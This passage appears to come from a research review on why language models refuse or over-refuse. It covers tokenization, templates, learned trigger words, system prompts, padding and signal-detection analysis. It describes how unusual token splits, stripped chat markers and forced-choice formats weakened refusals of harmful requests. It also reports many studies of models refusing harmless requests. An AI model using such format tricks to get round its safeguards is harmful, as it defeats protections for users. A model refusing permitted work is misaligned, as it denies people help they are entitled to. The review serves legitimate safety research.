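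Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested whether models treat different ways of splitting the same text into tokens as equivalent. They followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and compared its activations for the same programming problems split in different ways. The differences shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, where they grew. The model's success on problems with unusual splits improved most when its developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Even then, the model solved some problems only with an unusual split, and unusual splits made some easy problems harder.

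Refusals seem to carry over less well to unusual token splits. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that harmful compliance in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 tends to rise as a request's tokens depart further from the normal split. The paper explains this by arguing that safety training changes a model's replies mainly for the normal split. This is plausible, because Jain and colleagues show that a model can understand unusually split text well enough to act on it. But Jain and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and neither paper shows how unusual splits affect refusals of harmless requests.

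Chat users can't normally choose how their text is split into tokens, but they can change the split by adding spaces. Token counts from Anthropic suggest that Claude processes forty digits written together as about 14 tokens, because it groups them in threes. By the same rules, the spaced version would take about 80. Desyatirikov's spaced prompts therefore gave Claude very different input, although a person would see the same number. It is unknown whether this explains the refusals, since the classifier may split text differently.

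Chat markup, the control tokens that show whose turn it is, can also affect whether models refuse. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had learned safe behaviour from another model's outputs, removing different parts of the markup from HarmBench requests. Several of these changes, especially removing the start and end markers, left the newly trained models less safe than the models they started from. The effects of removing the user and assistant labels, or all of the markup, varied by model. No single part of the markup accounted for the whole loss of safety.

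### The form of the answer

A prompt can also restrict the form of the reply. *When Choices Become Risks* tested this with multiple-choice questions in which every option was unsafe and none allowed the model to decline.

This format often weakened refusals across the 14 models tested in *When Choices Become Risks* (2026). Adding an option to refuse or a short safety reminder reduced harmful compliance in several of the more capable models.

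This is less purely a change of layout than spacing is, because the prompt also supplies the harmful options and rules out a refusal. A model that picks a harmful option may be following the format too literally. In a small trial, fine-tuning on such questions cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance in one version of the format from 65% to zero, and the model still handled matching harmless questions as well as before.

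*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) found a much smaller effect of format. It trained small models to turn food orders into structured data and to refuse everything else, so the refusals were for irrelevance rather than harm. Across output formats, Qwen refused 95.9 to 99.0% of the inputs it should have refused, and LFM2 97.2 to 98.3%. Wrong refusals of real orders varied more, from 2.1 to 5.4% for Qwen and from 6.3 to 10.1% for LFM2.

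Politeness had a clearer effect than format. In one of the formats, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of the others. The artificial orders in its training data had no such phrases. At least 96% of the real orders it refused contained a word that was not in its training data, but so did 81% of those it answered. Unfamiliar words therefore made a refusal more likely but were not enough to cause one.

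## The view that refusal follows wording learned in training

Qwen's refusals of polite food orders probably came from a gap in its training data. Training data may also explain refusals more generally. On this view, a model refuses a request because it resembles requests the model learned to refuse, and the resemblance may be in wording unrelated to harm.

### How harmless wording comes to predict refusal

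Refusal triggers can arise because safety training doesn't mark which words made a request harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The deception justifies the refusal, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". If such phrases appear often in harmful examples and rarely in harmless ones, they predict refusal well.

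Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a simple relation to describe how refusals spread from one prompt to another:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a training prompt, y is the response the model learns to give, and x′ is another prompt. K measures how much updating the model's parameters to fit x also changes its output for x′. When K is high, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

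The team trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. K stayed high throughout training between toxic prompts and prompts that only sounded toxic, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. Two of the models came to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, and refusals of toxic-sounding ones passed 20%.

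K doesn't show why two prompts are similar, though, and wording is only one possible reason. For part of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. Nothing in the wording of that request seems likely to trigger a refusal, so the model may have become more likely to refuse any request.

Machine learning researchers call this general kind of problem shortcut learning. A model learns an easy cue that gives the right answer in training instead of the harder property its developers intended. When the cue works on nearly every training example, the model makes few errors for training to correct. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that models use layout as well as vocabulary as a shortcut for deciding when to refuse.

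They tracked a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded safe replies. During the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and so did the gap between the model's safety with and without its usual chat template. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept climbing, which they interpret as the model shifting from relying on layout to relying on alarming words. After that, the reward was near its maximum and the model learned very little. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average over-refusal on three benchmarks rose from 1.7% before such training to 74.3% after.

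The three phases are an interpretation of a few curves, and over-refusal would also keep rising in a model that was just lowering its threshold for refusing. Better evidence comes from the team's attempt to remove both shortcuts. When they left out the part aimed at layout, the dependence on the template returned but over-refusal stayed low. Leaving out the part aimed at vocabulary brought back over-refusal but not the dependence on the template. So the two problems seem at least partly separate.

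### A request to open a filing cabinet

To find refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in harmful requests from a safety training set, then rewrite each request with only the changes needed to remove the harm. They kept a rewrite as a trigger only if GPT-4o would answer it, and otherwise repeated the extraction. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a question about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

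GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. Level 1 keeps every object and action but uses different words. Level 2 can drop one element, and in this example it drops "legally". Level 3 can drop any number of elements. Here it also drops the cabinet, and the request becomes how to safely obtain documents from an office.

The team trained two models on a mixture in which harmful examples had a weight (α) of 0.2. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused very little before this training, received ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 2 received a "prefilled" variant, in which each training refusal follows a short agreeable opening so that the model learns to refuse even after a compliant start. The table gives refusal rates for the harmless requests.

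| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after prefilled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

After training, both models refused most of the triggers, but refused fewer requests as the wording moved away from the harmful examples. Llama 2 showed part of this decline before training, presumably because the vaguer requests look more innocent. But training also raised its refusal rate less for Level 3 requests than for the triggers, by 29 points compared with 45. In Llama 3, the increases were 43 and 68 points.

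The results depend on the mixture of training examples. With harmful examples alone (α = 1), ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that refused every trigger and 96.4% of the Level 3 versions. When a model refuses nearly everything, its refusals show little about which wording causes them.

Level 1 replaces much of the phrasing but barely changes how often the models refuse, which counts against the simplest form of the view. Refusals fell clearly only when the prompts lost their objects and actions. These models therefore seem to have learned something closer to a kind of situation (someone getting documents out of an office cabinet) than a set of phrases. None of the levels isolates a phrase such as "can you help me", so this experiment doesn't show how much generic help-seeking language contributes.

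Xue and colleagues also compared activations. They trained Llama 2, this time on harmful examples alone, and gave it harmless questions from the Koala dialogue set. For each question, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers with the most similar activations at the last token, averaging over the upper layers. The questions the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the questions it answered were.

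They take this as strong evidence that triggers anchor refusals, but a simpler explanation is that any two requests the model is about to refuse look alike, whatever the reason for the refusal. This model refused 94.7% of the triggers, and the activations at the last token before the reply probably already reflect a coming refusal. Measuring the similarity in the model before safety training would have avoided this problem.

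### Retraining on the triggers

If triggers cause over-refusal, a model that learns to answer them should over-refuse less. Xue and colleagues tested this by changing the harmless half of the training data. One version used about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and the other used 248 examples built from the triggers, with helpful answers. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

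| Test set | Before safety training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala dialogues | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL coding tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Harmful requests complied with** | | | |
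| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples reduce over-refusal on every set but slightly increase compliance with harmful requests. Every over-refusal rate in this table is still above its level before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings over-refusal below that level. The model still refuses more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

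JailbreakBench has harmful and harmless requests in the same format, which allows a rough calculation of d′ (how well the model tells them apart) and c (higher when the model is less ready to refuse). d′ was 0.88 and c was −2.14 after generic training, compared with 1.67 and −0.98 after matched training. The matched examples made this model less ready to refuse and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In a Qwen2.5 model that went through the same procedure, c rose from −1.92 to −1.42, but d′ rose only from 1.32 to 1.51. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and so few errors on the harmful ones, that rise in d′ may be noise.

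How close the examples were to the triggers also mattered. With harmless examples built from Level 2 rewordings, refusals of Koala questions went back up to 54.6%, almost as high as with generic data, and harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell to 3.5%. Such a large change from a small edit is the paper's best support for the idea that harmless examples have to resemble the harmful ones.

The comparison with generic data is somewhat suspect, however. The model trained with 22,000 ordinary examples refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which share hardly any wording with requests for help with crimes. Learned triggers can't easily explain that. The model seems instead to have started refusing nearly everything, which makes it a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of data from the same collection and described over-refusal as exceeding 20% on prompts chosen to sound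 toxic. The test sets and harmful examples differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but generic data evidently doesn't have to perform this badly.

Xue and colleagues scored all the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked this method on 200 replies from 32 models and found that it missed 41 of the 94 refusals that people identified. It did better on replies to XSTest's prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), agreeing with human labels on 90.0% of them, against 96.3% for a trained classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method for fine-tuned models, whose refusals tend to follow a template, and reports that Llama Guard 3 usually undercounted over-refusals in such models. Since Xue and colleagues' models had just learned template refusals, scoring errors are unlikely to explain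 gaps as large as 96% against 1%. The smaller differences in harmful compliance are less certain, because the search counts any reply without a stock phrase, even a useless one, as a success for the attacker.

### Changing the refusals, or a single word

*Refuse without Refusal* provides better causal evidence because it kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the refusals. Its models had no earlier instruction training, so their refusals came almost entirely from 256 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when each training refusal opened with a stock sentence followed by an explanation. It answered 71% when trained on the explanation alone, and 80% when the explanations named the requested action and its danger. In all three cases, it complied with 6% or less of the requests in each of two plainly harmful sets.

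The team then removed words from harmless prompts to see which ones most affected the start of the reply. They sorted the results by hand for 79 of XSTest's safe prompts. In the model trained with stock refusals, an isolated risky word had the most influence in 61% of prompts, and a word with little meaning in another 30%. In the model trained on explanations, words that carried the meaning of the request had the most influence in 99%.

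In a further experiment, the team tied stock refusals to one word at a time, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the 51 or so training requests containing the chosen word received a stock refusal, and the rest received explanations. The team then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. Compliance with "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72% in the version that targeted "shoot" and did not fall in the others. The pattern was the same for "steal", with a fall of 12 points, and "drug", with a fall of 10.

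Compliance with "money" questions fell the most, from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all four versions that targeted a different word. Only 6 points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, are therefore specific to "money". So refusals did attach to particular words, but some of the effect spread to words that had no stock refusals of their own.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight existing models. They added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. They also took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. When they replaced an unimportant word in the same prompts, refusals changed by at most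 2 points.

This is a large effect for one word, and it varies considerably between models. The team ranked more than 70,000 words by how far each pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal. The rankings for the other seven models correlated with this one at between 0.36 and 0.76. Words the researchers expected to reduce refusals, including educational and professional ones, did not do so.

It is less clear whether the models ignored meaning. When Zhang and colleagues added strongly alarming words to harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of its refusals, so the request had changed as the model interpreted it. They also point out that none of their experiments shows that safety training produced this sensitivity. Some evidence also links refusal more directly to harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What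 the Model Knows*, exchanged activations between matched requests and found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, although other model families behaved differently.

### Eighty claims and seven framings

The models in these experiments have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and large commercial models may have lost the cruder links between words and refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, current models consistently refused at most 1.7% of the prompts in OKTest and CoCoNot, two older sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their refusal rates were much higher on the newer FalseReject set, which suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

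The most relevant evidence on frontier models comes from *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which tested four of them with requests for dishonest debating tactics. Each prompt gave the model a claim, such as "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup", and asked it to deflect it. The prompts named three tactics: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing (whataboutism), attacking the speaker (ad hominem) and changing the subject (red herring). Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates in seven framings and sampled each combination five times per model, yielding 23,990 usable replies.

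Refusal rates for individual claims, averaged over the models and prompts, ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. The framing affected refusal rates far more than the choice of claim did. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused, so the table shows the other two models.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named tactic | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100% |
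| With a stated wish to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| As an example for students learning to spot manipulation | 0.6% | 0% |
| Model chooses one of the three tactics | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| No tactic named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No tactic named, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request rather than on the content of the claim, and cites Xue and colleagues' triggers as a consistent explanation. This inference is much weaker than the figures it is based on. The figures are solid enough, since two judge models agreed on whether the model had refused in 98.9% of replies, though no people checked their labels.

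The harm in these requests comes from the manipulation the user wants, which is the same whatever the claim. A dishonest way of dodging "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" is about as harmful as a dishonest way of dodging "Lake Baikal is located in Brazil". A model that judged harm perfectly would refuse the two requests at similar rates, so both explanations predict steady refusal across claims.

The spread of 11 points also understates the effect of the claims, because it averages in two models that refused almost nothing. For Claude and GPT together, the spread is about 22 points. Claude alone refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones. Kanke calls this the opposite of what a content-aware filter would do, but it can reasonably be defended, since helping someone dodge a plain fact is arguably worse than helping them dodge an opinion. In eight replies,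 Claude said it was declining because the claim was true.

The framings change what the user wants the text for. Someone who teaches students to recognise manipulation and someone who says they want to manipulate an opponent are making different requests, and most people would answer them differently. The replies also differed. Under the teaching framing, 89% to 99% of replies, depending on the model, named the tactic they were demonstrating, which makes them much less useful for deceiving anyone. Kanke acknowledges that the framings vary the role, the format and the stated intent at once. Each combination of framing and tactic also has only one wording, so the data can't separate the effect of a purpose from the effect of the words that express it.

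The tactic requested affected refusals nearly as much as the framing did. Claude refused 96.5% of plain requests for an ad hominem attack and 1.5% of plain requests for a red herring. Only the ad hominem prompts named an opponent, who was fictional. Insulting a named person is more harmful than changing the subject, so these refusals, too, may depend on the content of the request.

One comparison fits the wording view better. Claude refused almost every time when the prompt asked only for an ad hominem attack. When it could choose among the three tactics, it refused only 0.8% of the time and chose ad hominem most often, even though that prompt also named the opponent and gave no better purpose. Claude did attach heavy disclaimers to about three quarters of these replies, and a request that leaves room for a milder tactic is a little less harmful, but harm alone does not easily explain a gap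 of 96 points.

Framing doesn't always have the largest effect on refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models biology research prompts in five framings, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of them, depending on the framing. It refused even 91.7% of the harmless prompts in the baseline framing. Rates this high left little room for variation, and the subject seems to have mattered more than the framing. By contrast, Amazon's Nova Pro refused under 1% of prompts in four of the framings and 86.7% in the fifth.

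### What the view predicts for padding

If refusals follow wording learned in training, pure padding should make little difference, because it contains no trigger wording and leaves any triggers in the request unchanged. If it has any effect, it should lower rather than raise refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, because it makes the whole input less similar to the requests the model learned to refuse.

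Some results fit this view. Replacing an unimportant word hardly changed refusals in Zhang and colleagues' eight models. When *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) added random text to 128 harmful requests, a small Qwen model's activity along the refusal direction stayed high. The small average effect of book text on plainly worded harmful requests also fits the view, as does the rise in over-refusal when retrieved documents are harmful, since those documents contain alarming wording.

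Other results don't fit this view. Random tokens made GPT-4.1-nano refuse harmful tasks more often, whereas the view predicts a drop. Grok 4 Fast's falling refusals are compatible with the view but support it only weakly, because the model's task scores also collapsed. In Desyatirikov's audit, spaced digits drew refusals even though no alarming word accompanied them.

Supporters of the view could extend it from wording to layout, as Liu and colleagues do. A model or classifier might learn to associate refusal with anything that often appeared in harmful training examples. That could include unusual spacing, if the examples contained text that people had broken up to get past a filter. This explanation would also fit the stray-space experiment, in which training with the space present restored most of the refusals.

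However, the extended version can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to look for the feature in the training data first and then predict which models will react to it. None of the padding experiments did this, and only the developers could do it for commercial models. Still, long runs of random tokens are unlikely to have appeared alongside refusals in GPT-4.1-nano's training, so learned wording probably did not make it refuse more.

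## The view that models judge harm but move the threshold for refusing

A second view is that shifts like GPT-4.1-nano's happen because the context around a request changes how much evidence of harm a model needs before it refuses. On this view, the model still tells harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stays about the same and the criterion (c) moves.

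If this view is right, models should refuse more often as requests become more harmful. Changing a request's formatting, padding, length or position should also move refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same direction.

### How closely refusals follow harm

Current models separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones well. The six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* refused very few of XSTest's prompts but between 59.7% and 98.4% of the prompts in harmful sets. On JailbreakBench, which allows a fairer comparison, they refused 3 to 10% of the harmless requests and 70 to 96% of the harmful ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 to 3.1. Some over-refusal also comes from classifiers outside the model. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and the classifier in front of it blocked another 17.4%.

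*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that refusals rise by degrees. It tested 24 models on 576 requests for help changing who holds power. No request named a method, so an objectionable method could not explain a refusal. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gains power at nobody's expense, 14.5% when someone else loses power and the user gains none, and 23.6% when the user takes power from someone else. All 24 models showed this order. Refusals of power grabs also rose with the size of the party losing power, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society.

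That last result is hard to explain as a learned reaction to wording. Another 192 requests involved individuals, groups and societies in the same way but shifted no power. Models refused about a fifth of these for other reasons, but they didn't refuse more often when a society was involved, so mentioning a society was not enough to cause refusals.

The models also kept roughly the same ranking across types of request, as we would expect if each has its own threshold. When the user was an AI agent instead of a person, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power request. A lower threshold would produce a similar rise for every type of request. But the odds rose by only 43% for requests that shifted no power, and a model could reasonably think that an AI agent seeking power is more dangerous than a person doing so.

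*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on three wordings of each of 300 requests, which covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The paper gives refusal rates for only two levels, 0.3% for borderline requests (level 3) and 57% for likely harmful ones (level 4), and doesn't specify whether they describe one model or all four. The rate is higher for the more harmful requests, as the view predicts, but two rates can't establish a gradual rise over five levels, and the jump between them is very steep.

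Refusals were fairly stable across wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were consistent on 87 to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 on 75%. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused 40 to 60% of the time, and concludes that models nearly always comply or nearly always refuse. But each request had only three wordings, so its refusal rate could normally be only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The lack of rates between 40 and 60% is therefore mostly a result of the study's design.

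Gondil mainly tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, but predicted compliance and then refused only three times. It may have judged those 60 requests harmful and still answered them because its threshold for refusing was higher when it had to reply. The paper's d′ values, from 2.4 to 3.5, measure how well models predicted their refusals, not how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests.

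In computer security, refusals follow harm much less closely. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. For each one, the models had to analyse the code, build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused to build any proof of concept, whatever its rating. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the lower-risk ones and 12.8% of the higher-risk, a d′ of only about 0.6. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk ones and 75.8% of the higher-risk, so its d′ was below zero.

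The experts gave the same rating in only 52.5% of comparisons, but disagreement would normally obscure a difference rather than reverse it. More importantly, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters or from a switch to a fallback model. The results therefore mainly show that these filters are coarse, perhaps deliberately, and are weak evidence of how well the models judge harm.

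Stated purposes also had opposite effects on two of these systems. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%, and it still refused every risky one. With added context about the user, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%, while its compliance with safe ones did not change. Neither result settles whether the threshold for refusing moved. A moving threshold should affect both kinds of request, but Opus 5.5 already refused every risky request, and Terra probably refused too few safe ones for a fall to show.

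OLMo-3 is a clearer exception. Reblitz-Richardson tested it on requests made harmful by the user's intent, and its refusal rates at four rising levels of severity were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%.

### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether a request's surroundings move d′ or c by keeping the requests fixed and changing the system prompt. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or sticking to the evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts stated when it applied, and the third kind added what to do in doubtful cases. They wrote each level in three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

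Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. The table shows partial η², which measures how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
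|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 | .188 |

Models differed greatly in both d′ and c. The prompt family had a modest effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. Average c was lowest under "refuse" prompts, at .302, and highest under "answer" prompts, at .553. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts.

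Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily. Average c fell from .506 with vague prompts to .435 with explicit ones and .363 with those that covered doubtful cases, while average d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). One likely reason for the increase in refusals is that the longest prompts in most families, including the "answer" family, include instructions to refuse in certain cases, whereas the vague ones rarely mention refusal.

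The table converts these differences into refusal rates, which are easier to judge. The paper reports d′ for each model but c only as an average, so the table uses the average values of c with the d′ of Qwen-2.5-72B, which is fairly typical at 2.35.

| System prompt | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" family | .553 | 73% | 4.2% |
| "Refuse" family | .302 | 81% | 7.0% |
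| Vague, all families | .506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Covers doubtful cases, all families | .363 | 79% | 6.2% |

Switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would make such a model refuse 8 more of every 100 harmful requests and about 3 more of every 100 harmless ones. This trade-off is small, given that the two families of prompts contain nearly opposite instructions.

Other research finds that readiness can change while discriminability stays about the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calculated discriminability (d′) and the threshold (c) for agents deciding whether to hold back from a task. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ changed little, from 1.27 to 1.32. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, however, both rose. Dong and colleagues changed how readily four models judged an action worthwhile by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose activations they had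 altered. The training did not significantly change any model's ability to recognise when the action was worthwhile. Neither study is about refusing harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that pushing activations towards refusal raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, but strong pushes closed the gap between the two rates.

### Testing the inference from system prompts

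Changing a system prompt changes the model's instructions, so a model that refuses more after reading "Refuse requests that may enable harm" is following an instruction. This shows that c, the threshold for refusing, can move without much change in d′, the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It doesn't show that spaces or filler text move c, since neither is an instruction.

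A steady d′ also doesn't prove that the models judged harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their analysis measures refusals, not a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. A model that relied only on alarming wording could also have a high, steady d′ if such wording was more common in the harmful requests. XSTest makes this harder because its harmful and harmless requests share vocabulary. But 400 of the 600 harmful requests came from HarmBench, which has no harmless counterparts, so models could have separated many of them by style or topic.

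The analysis also counts any reply to a harmful request other than a refusal as a miss, even a clarifying question or a safe alternative. The "refuse" prompts may therefore have turned some safe replies into refusals, which would lower c without making anyone safer. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater classed as safe help, and it labelled six of those 27 as refusals.

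The main problem with the commercial models' results is the small number of harmful requests. The set of 28 requests that all 13 models shared had only eight, so a different decision on one of them changes the refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points. Repeating these eight requests under 72 system prompts shows how the prompts affect them, but not whether other harmful requests would behave similarly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ of 4.08 and Claude Opus 5.5's 2.88 are therefore too uncertain to rank the models. The main finding does not depend on the commercial models, since prompt family had a partial η² of .063 for d′ and .360 for c with the ten open models alone.

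Partial η² also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Random error in the two refusal rates affects d′ twice as much as c, because c is half the sum of their z-scores, so the same noise obscures more of any effect on d′. The raw differences are closer in size. Average d′ was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts, a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for c. But a change in d′ is split between the two refusal rates, while a change in c moves both by the full amount, so the effect of c on each rate is still more than twice as large.

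The formulas' assumption of equal spreads is also open to some doubt. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, examined the confidence of three small models in their answers to factual questions. If the spreads were equal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) for different thresholds would give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also holds for refusals.

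When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold changes d′ even if the evidence stays the same. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a model starts by refusing 81% of harmful requests and 7.0% of harmless ones. If its threshold rises until it refuses only 4.2% of harmless requests, it will refuse 76.5% of harmful ones, and the calculated d′ will rise from 2.35 to 2.45. This effect could explain part of the higher d′ under "answer" prompts. It could also hide a real loss of discriminability in a study where the threshold rises at the same time.

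The same problem occurs in memory research. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated experiments in which two conditions differed only in bias, and found that d′ often showed a false difference in sensitivity. They recommend a related measure, d_a, which allows for unequal spreads but needs data from several thresholds. Gupta and Tanwisuth could get such data for each model from their eight prompt families, but the curves they fitted assume equal spreads.

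### The same analysis for padding and formatting

A study of padding or formatting would need four numbers for each model and condition: how many harmful and harmless requests the model received, and how many of each it refused. The requests should be the same with and without the change, and the harmless ones should resemble the harmful ones in form. The study should count filter blocks and replies that neither refuse nor answer as two separate categories. Long inputs produce many replies of the second kind. Varying the system prompt as well would give several thresholds and let researchers check the assumption of equal spreads.

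No padding or formatting study of chat models discussed so far reports all this. Hadeliya and colleagues come closest by plotting refusal rates for both harmful and harmless tasks as the padding grows. Among safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3's threshold for flagging text rose on long inputs, but it also got worse at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, so the moving threshold explains only part of the change.

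A shift in threshold can also be hard to detect with few harmless tasks. Suppose padding left GPT-4.1-nano's d′ at 1.5 and only lowered its threshold, so that refusals of harmful tasks rose from 5% to 40%. Refusals of harmless tasks would then rise from almost nothing to about 4%, which is fewer than two of the 44 tasks. Researchers could easily miss so small a rise and wrongly conclude that the model had become better at recognising harm. Borderline harmless tasks would make the shift easier to detect because models refuse them more often.

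Even without those numbers, the size of the change is hard to explain by a moving threshold. If d′ stayed the same, an increase in refusals from 5% to 40% would mean that c fell by about 1.4, more than five times the average difference between "answer" and "refuse" prompts. Grok 4 Fast's fall from 80% to 40% or less would mean that c rose by at least 1.1. It would be odd for random tokens to move a threshold so much further than direct instructions do, although single models can react more strongly than the average. The view also doesn't explain why the same tokens would lower one model's threshold and raise another's. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

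## The view that many shifts are not judgements of harm

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. This leads to a third view, that many changes in refusal rates involve no judgement about harm. The model may decline because it can no longer do the task, or a safety classifier may block the request. The change may also come from the measurement, if a judge mislabels the replies or the model answers the same request differently across attempts.

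### Questions about an invented world

*Prompt Design at Scale* provides the clearest evidence that long inputs can make models decline harmless requests. Netanel Eliav asked five models about an invented world. A program built its 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures from random tables, so no model could have learned the facts in training. The models received about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of text about this world, as far as their context windows allowed.

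At each length, the models answered 20 questions of each of three kinds. Some asked for a fact in the text, some asked for a fact the text didn't give, and the rest contained a false premise. One false-premise question gave a star's width as 500,000 kilometres, when the text gave 412,000, and asked whether that was right. A good reply would correct the number, but the models increasingly declined to answer. Each rate in the table covers 240 replies, because Eliav asked every question three times in each of four formats.

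| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
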